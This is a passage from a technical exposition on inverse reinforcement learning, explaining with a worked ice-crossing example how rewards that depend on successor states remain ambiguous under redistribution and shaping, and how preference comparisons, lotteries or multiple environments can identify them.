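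Skalse and Abate draw a related distinction between two uses of IRL. They write that the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's true intentions when the aim is to imitate it, but that a match is crucial when the aim is to understand it, which is the aim they mainly have in mind. But they find the ambiguity unproblematic under a standard that treats two rewards as equivalent when both rank all policies alike. That standard is suitable for planning but too weak for an observer who wants to know whether the agent minds falling, because A and B count as the same reward under it.

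Rewards A and B lead to the same choices in the original environment, but suppose the agent could choose between a certain safe crossing and a certain fall, with the same rewards for each outcome as before. It would choose the safe crossing with reward A and the fall with reward B. So even if a reward function is only a summary of an agent's choices, the difference between A and B is more than a matter of notation, unless the agent could never face any other choice.

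## When the transition probabilities change

In warmer weather, the best choice under A can differ from the best choice under B. Suppose the chance of a fall rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the rewards stay the same. The expected reward of crossing is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10 under A and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 under B. Going around still earns 1, so an agent with reward A should now go around and an agent with reward B should cross.

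The reward that the MCE algorithm learned from the original behaviour does not show which of these is right. Under that reward, crossing the thinner ice is worth (0.476 + 0.119)/2 ≈ 0.30, which is 0.89 more than the −0.595 for going around, so an agent that plans with it crosses. This happens to be correct if the demonstrator's reward was B, but if it was A, the agent earns −10 on average when it could have earned 1. Crossing would have the higher learned reward even if the ice were certain to break.

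If the ice gets slightly worse, the better route can differ between A and B. If p is the chance of a fall, crossing is worth 10 − 40p under A and 10p under B. Both are above 1, the value of going around, only when p is between 0.1 and 0.225. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.23, going around becomes the better choice under A but not under B.

### Any expected reward is possible

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result about learning a reward in one environment and using it in another. Take any reward function R₁, any two sets of transition probabilities τ₁ and τ₂, and any target number L(s,a) for each state and action. Then there is a reward function R₂ with

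Σₛ' τ₁(s'|s,a) R₂(s,a,s') = Σₛ' τ₁(s'|s,a) R₁(s,a,s') for every state and action

Σₛ' τ₂(s'|s,a) R₂(s,a,s') = L(s,a) wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ

The first line makes R₂ an S'-redistribution of R₁ in the first environment. The second line sets R₂'s expected reward in the second environment to any value we choose, for each action whose transition probabilities have changed.

The proof takes one such state and action at a time. The unknowns are the rewards for the possible successors, and the two lines are linear equations in them. Such a pair of equations always has a solution unless the coefficients in one are a multiple of the coefficients in the other. If they were, τ₂ would equal kτ₁ for this state and action. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so k would be 1, and τ₁ and τ₂ would be the same. They differ by assumption, so a solution exists. Where τ₁ and τ₂ agree, R₂ can equal R₁.

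For example, suppose someone wants a reward function that values crossing at 2 when the chance of a fall is 0.2 and at 100 when it is 0.5. With x for a safe crossing and y for a fall, the equations are

0.8x + 0.2y = 2

0.5x + 0.5y = 100

and the solution is x ≈ −63.3 and y ≈ 263.3. Compared with A, the reward for a safe crossing has dropped by 73.3 and the reward for a fall has risen by four times as much, which is a multiple of D.

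If every successor is possible under τ₁, there is also a formula for a suitable change:

D(s,a,s') = c [τ₂(s'|s,a)/τ₁(s'|s,a) − 1]

For positive c, this rewards the agent for outcomes that become more likely in the second environment and penalizes it for outcomes that become less likely. Its average under τ₁ is zero, because each set of probabilities sums to 1. Its average under τ₂ is c Σₛ' (τ₂ − τ₁)²/τ₁, which is positive whenever the probabilities differ, so a suitable c produces any shift in the expected reward.

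Skalse and colleagues have in mind cases such as a robot that learns in a simulation whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's. Suppose R₁ is the true reward, τ₁ describes the simulation and τ₂ describes the real world. Data that stay the same when the reward is redistributed under τ₁ then leave the reward essentially unconstrained in the real world, if τ₁ and τ₂ differ in enough states. This applies to anything one can calculate from a Q-function, including the behaviour of all the standard demonstrators.

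### How large the rewards have to be

The theorem guarantees that a suitable R₂ exists but doesn't limit the size of its rewards, which may need to be extreme when the environments are close. Suppose the chance of a fall rises only from 0.20 to 0.21, and the expected reward of crossing must drop from 2 to −10. If x is the reward for a safe crossing and y is the reward for a fall, then 0.8x + 0.2y = 2 and 0.79x + 0.21y = −10, which gives x = 242 and y = −958. Moving 0.01 of probability from a safe crossing to a fall changes the expected reward by only a hundredth of the gap between the two rewards, so a drop of 12 requires a gap of 1,200.

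Reversing the agent's choice takes a smaller gap between the two rewards, just over 100, because the value of crossing only has to drop below 1. With rewards of 23 for a safe crossing and −82 for a fall, crossing is worth 2 at the old probability and 0.95 at the new one.

The same reasoning gives a bound for any number of outcomes. The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. At the edge of the ice, it is just the change in the chance of a fall. Let m be the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards for an action's outcomes. The differences τ₂ − τ₁ add up to zero, so subtracting m from every reward does not affect their weighted sum:

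|Σₛ' (τ₂ − τ₁) R| = |Σₛ' (τ₂ − τ₁)(R − m)| ≤ Σₛ' |τ₂ − τ₁| × ½ (highest reward − lowest reward)

The last expression is the total variation distance times the range of the rewards, so the expected reward can shift by at most this product. With two outcomes, the shift equals the product.

An observer who knows bounds on the rewards can therefore bound the expected reward after the transition probabilities change. Suppose the observer knows that crossing had an expected reward of 2 when the chance of a fall was 0.2, and that every reward lies between −100 and 100. The last column of the table gives the possible expected rewards of crossing as the ice gets worse.

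| Chance of a fall | Crossing under A | Crossing under B | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.21 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | −4.4 to 8.1 |
| 0.50 | −10 | 5 | −36.3 to 38.8 |

Even at 0.21, the observer can't be sure that crossing is still better than going around, but crossing is at most about 0.3 worse. At 0.5, the observer can infer very little from the known expected reward in the original environment.

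The errors add up over many steps. Suppose two reward functions are redistributions of each other under τ₁, the rewards for any one action's outcomes span at most M in either function, and no action's transition probabilities change by more than δ in total variation between τ₁ and τ₂. Both functions give each action the same expected reward under τ₁, and moving to τ₂ shifts each expected reward by at most δM, so the two can differ by at most 2δM per step. The expected returns of any policy then differ by at most 2δM/(1 − γ), which is 40 when δ = 0.01, M = 200 and γ = 0.9. The bound goes to zero as the environments become more alike. However, M must also cover outcomes that are possible under τ₂ but were impossible under τ₁, and behaviour in the first environment does not constrain the rewards for those outcomes.

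### Transfer to a new environment

Skalse and Abate consider any demonstrator whose behaviour redistribution does not affect. They show that if τ₂ differs from τ₁ for even one action in one state, then for every true reward there is another reward that produces the same behaviour under τ₁ but has different optimal policies under τ₂. They prove this by changing only that action's expected reward under τ₂. If the action was optimal under τ₂, a large enough decrease makes it suboptimal, and if it was not, a large enough increase makes it optimal.

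Their example is a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that an agent leaving at the top comes back at the bottom. On one version of the grid, every move goes where the agent intends. On the slippery version, a move to the right is equally likely to end in the cell to the right or in either of the cells diagonally above and below it, and moves in the other directions slip in the same way. Two reward functions can agree on the slippery grid that moving right is worth 1, moving left −1 and moving up or down 0, yet be exact opposites on the other grid. Here is one such pair:

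| Where the agent lands | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally to the right | +1 | +2 |
| Directly to the left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Directly above or below | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, moving right earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second reward, the same as under the first. Without slipping, it earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

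Skalse and Abate use the example to explain why a reward learned in one environment may fail in a very similar one. But the two grids are not very similar, since two-thirds of all moves on the slippery one miss their intended square. If only 1 per cent did, the second reward would have to be 199 instead of 2 for landing diagonally to the right, and −199 instead of −2 for landing diagonally to the left.

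They also measure how far apart the competing rewards can be in the new environment. They use a STARC distance that ranges from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1. Whatever the demonstrator does under τ₁, some pairs of rewards that fit its behaviour have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 under τ₂, however little τ₁ and τ₂ differ. The proof adds ever larger positive and negative multiples of a single redistribution to the original reward. When the chance of a fall is 0.21, D has an average of 0.5, so adding αD to A makes crossing worth 1.6 + 0.5α, which is 51.6 for α = 100 and −48.4 for α = −100. With large enough multiples, the original reward hardly matters and the two resulting rewards are close to opposites.

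A distance of 1 need not mean a large loss, though, because STARC metrics rescale rewards before comparing them. In a problem with a single choice between two actions, the distance is 1 whenever the rewards favour different actions, however slightly. When the chance of a fall is 0.23, the distance between A and B is 1, but an agent that wrongly crosses under A loses only 0.2. The theorem is therefore compatible with the total variation bound, which measures the loss in units of reward and assumes a limit on the rewards' size. The theorem applies to rewards of any size and uses a distance that ignores their size.

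Skalse and Abate show that behaviour in a single environment cannot guarantee a reward that is right in every environment. The standard they describe for such a guarantee is that two reward functions rank all probability distributions over trajectories from each state in the same way. This happens exactly when potential shaping and positive scaling turn one function into the other, so redistribution is not allowed. The standard is slightly stricter than agreeing on all policies under all dynamics, because some distributions over trajectories do not arise from any policy in any MDP. Their example of the difference, in which only one action earns any reward, also applies to the ice. Suppose going around earns 0, while a safe crossing and a fall earn 1 and 0.5 under one reward and 0.5 and 1 under another. Crossing is then the better action under both, whatever the chance of a fall. The two rewards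 rank all policies alike, even though only the first gives more for a safe crossing than for a fall.

### Mistakes about the demonstrator's environment

An observer can also be wrong about the environment in which the demonstrator acted. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 0.25 but the observer believes it is 0.2. Crossing is worth 0 under A, so an MCE demonstrator with α = 1 crosses only 27 per cent of the time. The observer correctly infers that crossing is worth 1 less than going around, but attaches this to the wrong probabilities:

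0.8x + 0.2y = z − 1

where z is the reward for going around. One solution is x = −20, y = 80 and z = 1. To the observer this is a perfect fit. On the real ice, however, it makes crossing worth 0.75 × (−20) + 0.25 × 80 = 5, so an agent that plans with it there will always cross, although the demonstrator usually went around.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the mistake is. If the observer assumes τ₁ while the demonstrator acts under τ₂, the learned reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies in any environment, or to be within any STARC distance less than 0.5 of the true reward.

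The figure of 0.5 comes from the ambiguity. In any environment other than the demonstrator's own, two rewards that produce the observed behaviour can be almost 1 apart. Because the behaviour is the same, the observer learns the same reward in either case, and it cannot be much closer than 0.5 to both. In the demonstrator's own environment, the problem is the observer's model. Rewards that fit equally well under τ₁ can be almost 1 apart under τ₂, and the observer has no reason to prefer the right one.

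Skalse and Abate prove matching results for an observer who assumes the wrong discount, with potential shaping in place of S'-redistribution. They find these results more surprising because researchers often choose a discount somewhat arbitrarily. They conclude from all their results that people should use IRL cautiously and check the learned rewards carefully. Their guarantees are for the worst case, and they acknowledge that an algorithm that looks for simple rewards may do better when the true reward is likely to be simple.

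### Rewards that depend only on the state and action

Skalse and colleagues point out that their theorem relies on rewards that depend on the successor state. But assuming a reward of the form R(s,a) does not help if the true reward does depend on the successor state. An observer who assigns crossing a single reward of 2, when the true reward is A, will expect the demonstrator to keep crossing after the thaw.

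Even a correct assumption may not be enough. Suppose the ditch is not terminal, and the only thing the agent can do there is climb out, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, consider two reward functions of the form R(s,a):

| Action | True reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 2 | 0.2 |
| Go around | 1 | 1 |
| Climb out of the ditch | 0 | 10 |

When the chance of a fall is 0.2, crossing is worth 2 under the true reward and 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 2 under the alternative, so a demonstrator behaves the same way under either. If the ice becomes perfectly safe, crossing is still worth 2 under the true reward but only 0.2 under the alternative, so an agent using the alternative needlessly goes around.

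The alternative comes from the earlier shaping example, which gives the ditch a potential of −10. Shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, but it must lower the reward for a fall alone. A reward of the form R(s,a) cannot treat a fall separately, so the alternative subtracts the average reduction, 1.8, from the reward for crossing. This averaging is a redistribution that makes the shaping term a function of the state and action, and it is correct only when the chance of a fall is 0.2.

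### Inferring the dynamics from choices

Batra studies the reverse problem, in which the observer chooses the reward and infers the transition probabilities. A function that averages to zero is useful here. The earlier example used a reward of +1 for a safe crossing, −4 for a fall and 0 for going around, which makes both actions optimal only if p, the chance of a fall, is 0.2. That reward is D divided by −10. So a function that doesn't affect behaviour under one set of transition probabilities lets the observer detect any other set.

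Batra's proof uses this idea in any state with at least two actions. If two sets of transition probabilities differ for one of those actions, then by the same linear independence as before, some reward for that action's outcomes averages 0 under the first set and 1 under the second. If all other rewards are zero, every action is optimal under the first set, but under the second that action is the only optimal one in its state.

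A state with only one action offers nothing to compare, and its transition probabilities can sometimes stay hidden. The full theorem says that two sets of dynamics lead to the same optimal actions for every transition reward exactly when three conditions hold:

1. They lead to the same optimal actions for every reward of the form R(s,a).
2. They agree on every action in every state that offers at least two.
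3. If they disagree in a state with only one action, then a reward of 1 for each visit to that state, and nothing otherwise, makes every action optimal in every state.

The third condition means that the agent's choices do not affect its discounted visits to the state. Batra's example has two states. In the first, both available actions lead to either state with equal probability. In the second, the only action always leads back to the first state under one set of dynamics, and leads to either state with equal probability under the other. No reward can reveal this difference, because the agent's choices do not affect how often it reaches the second state.

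If the agent can only climb out of the ditch, the ditch is also a state with one action. But of the two routes, only crossing can lead there, so a reward for being in the ditch favours crossing. The third condition therefore fails, and the agent's choice at the edge of the ice can reveal what happens when it climbs out.

Batra shows that transition rewards identify almost all dynamics in which every transition is possible, provided there are at least two states and at least one of them offers a real choice of actions. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so dynamics picked at random have zero probability of being among them. By contrast, rewards of the form R(s,a) leave 90 of the dynamics' 360 free dimensions undetermined when there are 10 states with 4 actions in each.

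Identification succeeds here because the observer sees the best response to every possible reward, while an observer in IRL sees the response to only one. Batra acknowledges that real data cover a limited number of tasks, and leaves open how much a finite or well-chosen set of rewards could reveal. In the ice example, a few rewards are enough to estimate p, the probability of falling. If a safe crossing earns −t, a fall earns 1 − t and going around earns 0, crossing is worth p − t, so the agent's choice shows whether p is above or below t. Ten such choices, with t set each time to halve the remaining range for p, determine it to within 0.001.

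This assumes that the agent has no other reward. Suppose instead that the observer's payments are added to reward A or B, with p = 0.2. Without payments, crossing is worth 1 more than going around. The agent becomes indifferent if it has to pay 1.25 for a safe crossing, or 5 for a fall. The observer can infer from the ratio of these amounts that a fall is a quarter as likely as a safe crossing, and from their size how much better crossing is than going around. But the amounts are the same under A and B. Any payment for an outcome adds the same average to both rewards, so as long as the ice stays the same, no schedule of payments will show whether the agent minds falling.

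## Evidence and assumptions that fix the successor-dependent part

At the edge of the ice, the agent can choose its route but not the outcome, so neither its behaviour nor its response to payments can distinguish A from B. But someone who watches recordings of past trips can compare the outcomes directly.

### Comparing recorded outcomes

Skalse and colleagues analyse this kind of data, which is a popular source for reward learning. A person repeatedly sees two *trajectory fragments*, each a run of consecutive transitions, and picks the better one. The person makes mistakes, and makes more of them when the two returns are close:

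P(prefers ζ₂ to ζ₁) = exp(βG(ζ₂)) / [exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))]

Here G(ζ) is the return of fragment ζ, and β sets how reliably the person picks the one with the higher return. Skalse and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine the reward for every possible transition exactly. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, which contains a state but no transitions and so has a return of zero. If P is the probability that the person prefers the transition, then

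R(s,a,s') = (1/β) log[P/(1 − P)]

Nothing here averages over successor states, because the fragment shows which one occurred.

With β = 0.1, a person with reward A prefers a fall into the ditch to the empty fragment 4.7 per cent of the time, and a person with reward B does so 73.1 per cent of the time. A few comparisons can therefore separate the two rewards, which no number of observed trips could do. Rejecting the fall five times in a row is more than 500 times as likely under A as under B. Estimating the size of the penalty takes many more comparisons. After 1,000, the estimate of −30 still has a standard error of about 1.5.

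The method doesn't depend on how a person would judge an empty fragment, which is hard to know. A fall is preferred to a safe crossing 1.8 per cent of the time under A and 73.1 per cent under B. But if every fragment has exactly one transition, the comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change their differences. That constant can matter if the agent influences how long the episode lasts.

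Comparisons of whole trajectories from a starting state leave slightly more of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons determine the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on unreachable transitions, where the potential must be the same in every starting state. In the ice crossing, this shaping subtracts the same number from all three rewards, so a fall remains 40 worse than a safe crossing under A. If the observer doesn't know β either, the rewards are also determined only up to multiplication by a positive number.

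If a person never makes mistakes, their comparisons give only the order of the returns, because the distance between two returns is inferred from how often the person makes mistakes. The order is enough to tell A from B, since a fall is worse than nothing under A and the best available outcome under B. But it is not always enough to determine whether the agent should cross. If a fall were worth −50 and the other rewards were as in A, the order would be the same as under A, but crossing would have an expected reward of −2 and the agent should go around.

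Behaviour has the opposite weakness, so combining it with comparisons helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither of two data sources determines the other, using both always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. Suppose an observer knows that going around is worth 1 and infers from behaviour that crossing has an expected reward of 2. The rewards for a safe crossing, x, and a fall, y, then satisfy y = 10 − 4x. If the observer also learns from perfect comparisons that a fall is worth less than 0, x must be above 2.5. This rules out B, but a fall could still be worth −1 or −390.

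A policy's Q-function and the exact returns of whole trajectories together fix the reward of every reachable transition when the discount is below 1. The Q-function alone determines the reward up to S'-redistribution. The returns alone determine it up to changes on unreachable transitions and shaping with a potential of zero in the starting states. With a discount below 1, the only change that is both a redistribution and a shaping term is zero, so combining the two sources removes the remaining ambiguity on reachable transitions.

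### Lotteries that no policy can produce

One can also ask people to choose between lotteries over trajectories, such as one that gives a safe crossing with probability q and a fall otherwise. Under reward A, this lottery is worth 10q − 30(1 − q), which exceeds the reward of 1 for going around when q is above 0.775. Under reward B, it is worth 10(1 − q), which exceeds 1 when q is below 0.9. Both people accept the lottery at q = 0.8, as on the real ice. At q = 0.95 only the person with reward A accepts it, and at q = 0.5 only the person with reward B does.

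A policy also produces a lottery over trajectories. An agent that crosses with probability c crosses safely with probability 0.8c, falls with probability 0.2c and goes around with probability 1 − c. Changing c changes how often the agent crosses, but safe crossings remain four times as likely as falls. Comparing lotteries with that ratio cannot reveal redistribution. The question with q = 0.95 uses a different ratio, so it provides the same evidence as a change in the ice without requiring one.

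Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences among all lotteries over possible trajectories from the starting states determine the reward up to three changes: multiplication by a positive number, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes on unreachable transitions. The proof applies the classic result on lotteries and utility functions, with the return as the utility. Adding a constant to the return of every such trajectory amounts to this kind of shaping. The ranking of all policies covers a much smaller set of lotteries, so it allows redistribution as well as scaling and shaping.

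In the ice crossing, answers to the lottery questions determine how the three outcomes are spaced. Under A, going around is 9 below a safe crossing and a fall is 40 below it, so the person is indifferent between the lottery and going around when the chance of a fall is 9/40, or 0.225. Choices between lotteries can't show whether a fall is below zero, because the zero point is arbitrary.

The theorem assumes that people value a lottery by its expected return, which risk-averse people do not do. It also assumes that people can give sensible answers about probabilities they may never have faced.

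### What people judge

A person comparing two recordings may judge the agent's decisions more than its luck. Someone who thinks crossing was the right choice might rate a trip that ended in the ditch as highly as one that reached the far side. Regret-based models of preference formalise this by assuming that people score a fragment by its optimal advantages, which measure how far its actions fell short of the best ones available.

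The advantage of crossing is zero however the crossing ends, and the advantage of going around is −1. The table gives the probability that the person prefers a fall to each alternative when β = 0.1.

| Alternative to the fall | Judging by return, reward A | Judging by return, reward B | Judging by advantage, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty fragment | 4.7% | 73.1% | 50% |
| Safe crossing | 1.8% | 73.1% | 50% |
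| Going around | 4.3% | 71.1% | 52.5% |

The last column is the same for A and B. Skalse and colleagues prove that the advantage function determines the reward only up to S'-redistribution and potential shaping. Observing a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can't narrow the reward further, and neither can any number of comparisons based on advantages.

A learning algorithm that wrongly assumes people judge by return would convert the percentages in the last column into a reward of 0 for either outcome of crossing and −1 for going around. This reward fits the comparisons perfectly, so the algorithm would not detect the problem. The reward also ranks all policies correctly on the original ice, but it makes falling exactly as good as crossing safely, which the person never said.

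Real judgements may mix return and advantage. If someone's score for a trip is a quarter of its return plus three-quarters of its advantage, a fall would score 10 below a safe crossing under A, instead of 40 below. An observer who assumed that scores were returns would get the sign of this difference right but its size badly wrong. The wording of the question may therefore matter as much as the number of answers, because "Which outcome would you rather have?" and "Which agent chose better?" concern different parts of the reward.

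### Watching the demonstrator on different ice

If questions are impractical, the observer can watch the same demonstrator in several environments. Each set of transition probabilities gives one linear equation for the rewards of an action's outcomes. Suppose crossing has an expected reward of 2 when the chance of a fall is 0.2, and −10 when it is 0.5:

0.8x + 0.2y = 2

0.5x + 0.5y = −10

The only solution is x = 10 and y = −30, which is reward A. If the expected reward on the thinner ice had been 5, the solution would have been reward B. In general, finding the rewards for an action with k possible successors requires k environments whose transition probabilities for that action are linearly independent. An environment whose probabilities are a weighted average of the others' adds no new information.

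These equations use expected rewards, but behaviour reveals only how crossing compares with going around. If d is the amount by which crossing is better and p is the chance of a fall, observations at two values of p give

x − y = (d₁ − d₂)/(p₂ − p₁)

An MCE demonstrator with reward A and α = 1 crosses 73 per cent of the time at p = 0.2, so d₁ = 1, and 27 per cent of the time at p = 0.25, so d₂ = −1. The difference in reward between a safe crossing and a fall is therefore 2/0.05 = 40. The rewards are z + 9 for a safe crossing and z − 31 for a fall, where z is the reward for going around. They equal 10 and −30 only if the observer fixes z at 1. The freedom to choose z is again potential shaping, with the potential of the starting state.

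The two environments should be neither too similar nor too different. If they are close, dividing by a small p₂ − p₁ magnifies the errors in d₁ and d₂. If the second is much more dangerous, the demonstrator hardly ever crosses, so the observer can't estimate d₂. The table gives the approximate standard error of the gap for a demonstrator with reward A, after 1,000 trips at p = 0.2 and 1,000 in the second environment.

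| Chance of a fall in the second environment | Trips on which the demonstrator crosses | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 65% | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 27% | 2.0 |
| 0.28 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 0.35 | 0.7% | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.002% | No usable estimate |

At p = 0.5 the expected rewards would be ideal for telling A from B, but the demonstrator crosses only about once in 60,000 trips. Seeing no crossings in 1,000 trips is still enough to reject B, under which the demonstrator would cross on 98 per cent of trips, but it doesn't show how bad a fall is.

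### Results for several experts

The literature usually calls the demonstrators experts. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two of them can be enough. Both experts are MCE demonstrators with the same reward function, but they have different discounts or act under different transition probabilities. The reward is then identified up to a constant if the pair of environments is *value-distinguishing*. This means that whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

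w₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ' τ₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ' τ₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s')

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. Each side is a shaping term, averaged over successor states in one of the environments. A change to the reward escapes notice only if it looks like shaping to both experts, and in a value-distinguishing pair only the constants do.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and I the identity matrix. The condition uses a matrix that has I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action, with the blocks for different actions stacked vertically. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when this matrix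 has rank 2|S| − 1. With 10 states and 4 actions, the matrix has 40 rows and 20 columns, so identifying the reward requires rank 19. The rank can never be 20, because constant functions always satisfy the equation. Rolland and colleagues extend the condition to three or more experts, and warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can easily change a matrix's rank.

Both papers assume a reward of the form R(s,a). Cao and colleagues remark that letting the reward depend on the successor state adds no generality in a fixed environment, since one can replace such a reward with its average over successor states. This is no longer true with two environments, because the same transition reward has a different average in each.

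If the true reward is A, their theorem doesn't apply to the two kinds of ice. A single reward for crossing would have to be 1 more than the reward for going around at p = 0.2, and 1 less at p = 0.25. No reward of the form R(s,a) fits both, and the theorem allows for cases where no consistent reward exists. An observer who meets this contradiction can conclude that either the reward depends on where the agent lands or the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

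The contradiction can disappear if the ditch isn't terminal. Suppose the only action there is to climb out, which ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. A reward of 10 for crossing and −44.4 for climbing out makes crossing worth

10 − 0.9 × p × 44.4 ≈ 10 − 40p

which is its value under A for every p. This time the fit is not misleading. Potential shaping turns A into the new reward by moving the cost of a fall to the next step, so the two rewards lead to the same behaviour on any ice. The same trick works whenever the reward is the sum of a part that depends on s and a and a part that depends only on s', provided that the second part is zero in terminal states. It fails when the value of an outcome depends on which action led to it.

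Identifying a transition reward generally requires many more environments than identifying a reward of the form R(s,a). With 10 states and 4 actions, an MCE policy provides 30 independent numbers, three for each state. R(s,a) has 40 numbers, which need to be determined only up to a constant, so two environments can be enough. A transition reward has 400 numbers. Shaping accounts for 10 dimensions that no change in the transition probabilities can reveal, which leaves 390. If every transition is possible, the observer needs at least 390/30 = 13 environments.

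Observing experts with different discounts cannot replace observing them under different transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues show that two experts in the same environment with different discounts can identify a reward R(s,a) up to a constant, as long as the actions differ enough in where they lead. For a transition reward, this determines only the average r(s,a) over successor states. Redistributing reward across those states while preserving the average changes neither expert's behavior, whatever their discounts.

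Some parts of a reward can't be recovered from experts' behaviour, however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues consider *exogenous* variables, which evolve independently of the agent and of everything else in the state, as the weather does. The agent at the edge of the ice may enjoy sunshine, but neither route makes it more likely. The observer can therefore add a bonus for sunny days to any reward that fits, and the new reward will still fit every expert's behaviour. An exogenous variable may still influence other things, such as the strength of the ice.

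Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study how precisely an observer must know a reward R(s,a) to use it in another environment, when the demonstrator may have safety limits. They prove that a learned reward gives the right behaviour under all transition probabilities close to the original ones, and under any safety limits, only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. To prove this, they find two nearby sets of transition probabilities such that no other reward gives the right behaviour under both. The requirement is looser in one respect for transition rewards, because shaping with any potential is harmless under all dynamics, whereas R(s,a) requires averaging the shaping term over successor states, which makes it harmful under some dynamics.

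How much the environments differ also matters. Cao and colleagues observe that when the equations are close to having extra solutions, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference between two environments with *principal angles*, which generalise the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. Here the two spaces are those of the averaged shaping terms in each environment. The smallest angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The paper proves that the second angle controls the error when the learned reward is used in a new environment, and that a larger angle gives better transfer. For the two kinds of ice, p₂ − p₁ is a similar measure of difference.

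Even when an observer can choose the environments, the best choice depends on the unknown reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a two-phase method. The learner cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then always requests a demonstration in the environment that would add the most information to what it has already collected. Villin et al. prove that the loss in the worst environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

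Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and the action. Their guarantee therefore covers a fall only if the fall is modeled as a state where the agent still acts, for example by climbing out of the ditch. It doesn't cover reward A when the ditch is terminal.

### Restricting the form of the reward

An observer with data from a single environment can still remove the ambiguity by assumption, most commonly by assuming that the reward has the form R(s,a). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL and the branch of econometrics that infers people's preferences from their choices over time, and it formulates both with rewards of this form. Skalse and colleagues note that, under this assumption, the Q-function identifies the reward uniquely.

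It identifies only the average, so an observer who mistakes that average for the whole reward will wrongly expect a demonstrator with reward A to keep crossing after a thaw. The error can't be detected from data collected on the original ice because, as Cao and colleagues prove, any policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state is one an MCE demonstrator would follow under some reward R(s,a).

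This matters because, as Rawat and Rust describe, economists infer preferences partly to predict the effects of policies that have no close precedent. In one example from their survey, researchers estimated a model of Danish car owners under Denmark's high tax on new cars, then used it to study other tax rates. An estimated r(s,a) carries over to a new policy if the policy does not change the probabilities of each action's outcomes, or if the outcomes matter only through what people do next. If the policy changes the probability of an outcome that people care about directly, r(s,a) itself will change.

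A modeller can justify R(s,a) by giving each outcome its own state, but the ambiguity then reappears as potential shaping, as in the construction with outcome nodes.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state of arrival, R(s'). For the ice crossing, let f be the reward for reaching the far side by either route, and d the reward for landing in the ditch. A demonstrator that crosses 73 per cent of the time with α = 1 gives

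0.8f + 0.2d = f + 1

so d − f = 5. The observer concludes that the ditch is worth 5 more than the far side. Going around always leads to the far side, so under this assumption the only thing that crossing can offer is a chance of falling in. Anyone who crosses must want to fall. If the true reward is A, this is the opposite of the truth. A person with reward A crosses because a safe crossing is worth 9 more than going around, and R(s') has no way to represent that.

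In larger problems, R(s') usually identifies the reward up to a constant. To see when, write u(s') = R(s') + γV(s') for the reward for arriving in a state plus the discounted value of carrying on from there, where V includes the bonus for randomness. An MCE demonstrator's choice between actions a and b reveals

Σₛ' [τ(s'|s,a) − τ(s'|s,b)] u(s') = α log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)]

The differences between a reference action's transition probabilities and those of every other action, collected over all states, form a matrix. If this matrix has rank |S| − 1, the equations determine u up to a constant. The observer can then calculate the Q-values from u, then V, and finally R(s') = u(s') − γV(s'), also up to a constant. If the rank is lower, a non-constant function can be added to u without affecting any choice, so the reward is not identified. Rolland and colleagues give the same rank condition for two experts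 who differ only in their discounts, and note that it also determines whether one expert is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the current state.

With 10 states and 4 actions there are 30 rows of differences, and only 9 of them need to be independent. The ice crossing has just one row, which is enough to fix the difference between its two arrival states. If there were a shallow ditch and a deep one, each with a 0.1 chance, the behaviour would show only that the two ditches are worth 5 more than the far side on average.

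Unlike the assumption that reward has the form R(s,a), this assumption can be shown to be false in a single environment. In the larger example, the policy gives 30 numbers to determine 9 unknowns, so if the reward depends on the action, usually no values of the unknowns will fit all 30. The ice crossing gives one number for one unknown, so the assumption fits perfectly even when it is false. A second environment reveals the error, because if the demonstrator has reward A, behaviour at p = 0.25 implies that the ditch is worth 4 less than the far side, not 5 more.

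There are assumptions between these two extremes. Suppose the demonstrator can also cross slowly, with a 0.1 chance of falling, and the observer assumes that each outcome of a crossing has the same reward at either speed. The rewards for a safe crossing and a fall then appear in two equations:

0.8x + 0.2y = z + 1

0.9x + 0.1y = z + 5

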